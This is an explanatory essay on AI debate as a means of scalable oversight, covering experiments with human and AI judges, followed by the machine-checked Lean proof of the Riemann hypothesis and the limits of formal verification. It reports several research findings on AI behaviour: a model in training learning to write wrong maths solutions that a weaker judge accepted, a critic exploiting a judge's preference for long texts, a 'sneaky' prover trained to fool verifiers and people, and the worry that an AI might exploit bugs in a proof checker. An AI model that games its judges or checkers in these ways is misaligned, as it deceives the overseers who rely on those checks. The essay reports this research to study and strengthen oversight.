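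The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the debate can run for as many turns as the problem needs. Using it for oversight also assumes that training produces such debaters. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with people. Theorists have had the most trouble with the assumption of unlimited computing power.

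### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could refute Alice because he could count the primes in each range. But an honest debater cannot always locate the error. Barnes and Christiano had seen this happen in debates between people, and in *Debate update* (2020) they called it the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose Alice gives a thousand-step argument for a false conclusion. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but he cannot tell which. If he challenges a step at random, he will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. Alice may not know where the flaw is either, so questioning her would not reveal it. The judge cannot distinguish this debate from one in which Alice's argument is sound and Bob refuses to accept it.

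*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoided the problem by having debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead relieved Bob of having to find the flaw. In their prover–estimator debate, Alice is the prover and breaks her claim into steps. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true. Alice must then pick a probability, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that claim in the next round. If neither of them can find a mistake, Bob wins. For the thousand-step argument, Bob could give every step a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

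0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion, and Alice cannot show that any of Bob's numbers is far off.

The researchers proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. But this protection also means that Alice can lose with a sound argument. Even if all thousand steps are true, each of Bob's estimates is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps do not overturn the conclusion. Long arguments in which every step must be true are not stable.

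In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a wrong one at random, and ten picks would catch her about 95 per cent of the time. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob would probably have to check all 50. The new protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

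This guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average. But if the judge cannot assess a paper directly, the debaters have to break down the claim about it too, and Bob's chance of following the error falls by another factor of four at each level. After three levels it is 1 in 64, so they would have to repeat the debate many times. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming more about how human judgment works.

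### Experiments with people as judges

In an early experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, but the arguments did not help them answer correctly (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The team then added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without any arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

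Longer debates worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. In comparison sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with language models as debaters.

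Two later experiments used real-world topics instead of a hidden story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with strong views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments. In both experiments, the judges gave an answer before hearing any arguments, and the table shows these first answers in place of answers from a group without help.

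| Study | Debaters or adviser | No help (% correct) | Single adviser (% correct) | Debate (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50, by guessing | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50, by guessing | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.4 (adviser group), 63.2 (debate group) | 60.0 | 70.1 |
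| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 (adviser group), 41.3 (debate group) | 48.8 | 57.6 |

Debate beat the single adviser in every row except the one with GPT-4, which quoted little useful evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. This is the most encouraging result for the theory, because it suggests that persuasive skill can help the judge when the debater has an opponent. But the result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a different story.

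Carro and colleagues' experiment is the newest and has the weakest result. Its debate group improved by 16 points, which is unlikely to be chance, but started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With about 90 judges, the group's final score of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing, and its difference from the adviser group could also be chance. When the researchers combined several judges' verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy reached 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the case after the debate brought no further improvement.

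All these comparisons somewhat overstate debate's advantage, because real advisers are not wrong half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in about 84 per cent of cases when the adviser defended the truth and 37 per cent when the adviser defended a falsehood. At those rates, judges would have been right more often with an adviser than with debate if the adviser was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. But an overseer's job is to catch the adviser's errors, and judges were right 70 per cent of the time with debate, against 37 per cent with an adviser who was wrong. People also struggled to judge a lone adviser in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where those who were unsure of an answer found AI models equally persuasive whether the models argued for a truth or a falsehood.

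### AI judges when nothing is hidden

People cannot judge every debate, so developers would probably use AI models to judge most of them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden. Carro and colleagues also found mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

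*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation based on tests with programming and logic problems. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer, and no debater had to defend an answer it assessed as wrong. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The critic in those three pairings was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that the critic needs to be better at recognising wrong answers, since a critic no better than the judge at this has little to add.

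Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. For problems like these, most of the benefit came from one independent critique, such as an input for which the program gives the wrong output. This fits the result for two-sided chatbot explanations, which also gave readers a specific objection to consider.

### Training answers that a weaker judge can check

The experiments above used debate to judge answers from existing models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate for its original purpose, which was to train models. They trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training with an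 answer key reached 77.3 per cent.

The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A 150-word limit prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. So a developer has to know the judge's weaknesses well enough to write rules against exploiting them.

Prover–verifier training aims to produce solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier model to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that fooled it, then retrained the verifier on the results and repeated the process. As training went on, people with limited time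 became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model skilled at deceiving people, which a developer must keep out of use.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as a model that the researchers trained for correct answers alone. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when a person has to approve each answer, though a company whose customers mainly compare accuracy has a reason to reject it.

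### What debate asks of the judge

Narrowing a dispute spares the judge most of the work, but it makes the verdict depend on very few checks. Many people would guess that 91 is prime, and a judge who did so would rule for Alice, even though Bob had made no mistake. Adding checks does not fully solve this problem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a single AI and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. In this model, each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. Someone who carries out 99 per cent of checks correctly could reject about a quarter of true claims if each claim takes 30 checks.

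Judges also have to follow rules that may feel unnatural. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater can win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent's other points remain attractive. Judges must also hear the reply before they decide. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the judge had stopped after one round, so neither side had answered the other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes asking less of judges by having the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify. This gives up some of the protection provided by an opponent who gains by exposing errors.

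Even a debater trying to win can point out only the errors it recognises. In most of these experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model, so they were likely to miss the same errors, and neither would point those out to the judge.

Debate also tests whether an answer is right without showing how the system reached it. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency". Suppose two debaters argue about whether April belongs in tenth place. One shows that she has the third-best qualifications for the job, the other cannot refute this, and the manager invites her to an interview. The manager has corrected the decision without learning that April's employment gap caused her low rank, so the system will also mark down the next applicant with a gap. The debaters could argue about the cause, but to settle that dispute the manager would need a fact such as April's rank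 when the company reruns the system without the gap.

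## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The judge of a debate examines only the few steps in dispute, but if an AI writes its argument in a formal language, a computer can check every step. People can then accept the conclusion without reading the argument. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, before any of them understood it.

### Seventeen million lines

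Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part ½. If this is true, it limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from the standard estimate.

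On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports him saying that the proof would be far too long for any human to check if it were printed in the usual form. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

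Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes his own checks at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's checking program accepted every one. A separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. These theorems include a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

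On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they replaced some parts with entirely different arguments. But the theorems were the same, so people who had already checked what the original proved did not need to read anything new.

### How a program checks a step

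A small program called the kernel determines whether Lean accepts a proof. Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, and the next line concludes that 12 is even. The kernel substitutes 12 into the general rule, which then requires 12 to be a multiple of 4, and checks that the line supplies that fact. If the line supplied a result about 14 instead, the kernel would reject it. Persuasive wording has no effect because the kernel only tests whether each step follows the rules.

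Kernels can have bugs, so people run several checkers written in different programming languages. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof assumes standard set theory is consistent, and that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain errors. To guard against those errors, Lean's developers made a second version in another language.

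Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, and Rubinstein used Anthropic's coding agent to run his checks. This is less worrying because nobody has to trust one run of one program. The files are public, dozens of people compiled them, and outside programmers contributed several of the checkers, so a false proof would have had to get past all of these. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

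### What people still have to read

The checkers establish that the proof follows from its axioms, but people have to make sure that it proves the intended theorem. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis takes only a few lines. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = ½

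The formal statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there. Without the condition, if that value were zero, 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, gives a simpler example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system.

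A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines a prime as a number divisible by 1 and itself. This leaves out the word "only", so every positive whole number counts as prime. The proof then takes one line, since any even number n above 2 is 1 + (n − 1). Every checker would accept it, although it would establish nothing about actual primes.

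People also have to check the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Andrew Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these lets a proof choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.

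The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect, because experts had already checked its statement. When the company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, the definitions alone took about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The post also examines 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

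### Reliability in place of reasons

Some philosophers think that people can rely on a system they do not understand if they have good evidence that it is reliable. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They were justified in using these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked. London concluded that doctors should judge medical AI mainly by careful tests of its accuracy, and that demanding an explanation could harm patients if it meant using a less accurate system.

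In 2021, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defended computational reliabilism, a more general version of this view. On their account, people are justified in believing a system's result if the process that produced it usually gives correct results. People can gather evidence of this without following the computation, by testing the system, checking that its results hold up when conditions vary, looking at its past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge.

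The Riemann proof fits this view, but the reliable process is the checking, not Claude. If Claude wrote 1,000 proofs and 900 contained errors, a sound checker would reject those 900, and Claude's poor record would be no reason to doubt the other 100. An AI that diagnosed 1,000 patients and was right about 950 would have a far better record, but a doctor who knew only that record could not tell which 50 patients had the wrong diagnosis. Similarly, Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy did not show which of its outputs were wrong.

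### When conditions change

A system that has been reliable in the past may meet conditions in which nobody has tested it. This happened to Lean in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls that for many years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. Then AI models became good at finding such bugs and began to write much larger proofs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner has not seen one do so unasked. Lean's good record with proofs by people was weaker evidence about proofs by AI, so Breitner built con-leche, which has a mathematical guarantee as well as a record.

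Some of the checks also show what a system should do in unfamiliar conditions. An older version of con-leche did not support one kind of definition in Alpöge's proof, so it returned no verdict, and Sutherland then used a newer version that did. Many medical classifiers, by contrast, give a diagnosis even for a patient unlike any in their training data. Drug trials have a similar limit, because a drug that works in most adults may harm people whom the trial left out. Knowing the drug's mechanism can help doctors foresee such harm, which is a reason to look for the mechanism even when the drug works.

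### When someone has to answer for the reasons

The philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on AI requires only established reliability. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni (2026) reply that when people rely on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the matter, and others can ask that person for reasons and hold them responsible for bad advice. If no human understands an AI's result, no one can fill that role.

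This objection is weak against accepting a theorem, because anyone who doubts the Riemann proof can run a checker instead of taking Claude's or Alpöge's word for it. The objection is much stronger when a decision affects someone's rights. If a lender told Dana only that its system was right 95 per cent of the time, she couldn't show that its decision about her was one of the errors. Durán and Jongsma accept part of this point. They hold that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result, but that acting on it requires further reasons, including ethical ones.

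### Science that no human understands

Few people dispute that the Riemann hypothesis is now proved, but there is disagreement about how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understood this proof yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The Association for Human Mathematics published a protest against presenting such work as progress in mathematics. Other researchers dismissed the protest as a profession protecting itself.

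Heidari and Mohseni take a more moderate position. They distinguish verified findings, which people have checked by accepted methods, from understood findings, which people can also explain, defend and challenge. They argue that people may use a verified finding that nobody can explain, but that papers should say so and funders should pay for the work of understanding it. They compare AI proofs with the 1970s proof of the four-colour theorem, for which a computer checked more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program. An AI's proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

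Emmanuel Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, fears that science will come to resemble chess, in which grandmasters trust a computer's move because it wins, even when they cannot explain it. Scientists could use a theory they cannot explain to predict experimental results without knowing when it would fail. This is a serious worry in biology and physics, where people can test a theory only on some cases. It does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis in the same way, because the proof covers every zero.

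Mathematicians who cannot follow the proof can still use the theorem in other work, but they cannot yet explain it or adapt its method to new problems. If understanding is a set of abilities, they lack some of those abilities. Rubinstein has begun writing a guide for them with the help of several AI models. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims that it does not prove outright. A guide written with AI could be plausible but wrong, but mathematicians can compare it with the Lean code or formalise its arguments and have a computer check them.

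Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that even a computer-checked proof would need publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians to win the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize. A reliable check is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true. Heidari and Mohseni are right that science also aims at more than reliability, but their argument gives no reason to doubt the result.

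### Why a credit decision is different

Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis said long before anyone proved it. No one has a comparable statement of what makes April the third-best applicant, or of how many civilian deaths a military advantage could justify. A company could define the best applicant and prove that its system always follows the definition. But if the definition penalised employment gaps, April would still rank tenth, and the proof would be as valid as the one-line proof about primes.

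A proof can also start from incorrect information. At Minab, a program could have validly proved that the building was a legitimate target according to the database and the targeting rules, even though it was a school. Similarly, whether a mole is a melanoma depends on the tissue, so no proof can establish it from a photograph alone.

Parts of these decisions have exact rules, and a computer can check those parts. Aditya Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The table gives other examples of what a computer might prove.

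| Decision | What a computer might prove | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Two applications that differ only in district get the same result | Whether another detail, such as the applicant's bank branch, stands in for the district |
| Medicine | A recommended dose never exceeds the recorded limit for the patient's weight | Whether the diagnosis is right and the limit suits this patient |
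| Military targets | No approved target is on the list of protected sites, and someone has verified every listing in the past year | Whether the list is complete, who is in the building, and whether the expected harm is acceptable |

The lender that refused Dana would fail the first of these tests, because it would have approved her at an address outside the listed districts. An analyst can see this at once if the lender uses a short formula. Proving such a property for a large neural network is much harder, but a lender could use the network only to produce a few inputs to a simple formula, then prove properties of the formula.

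Formal checks can also limit what a system is able to do. Amazon's cloud business uses a language called Cedar to write rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar in Lean, then test whether the software customers use behaves like the model. A company could use such rules to stop a software agent from deleting customer records, whatever reasons the agent gave. If the agent's job includes deleting some records, a person still has to decide which ones.
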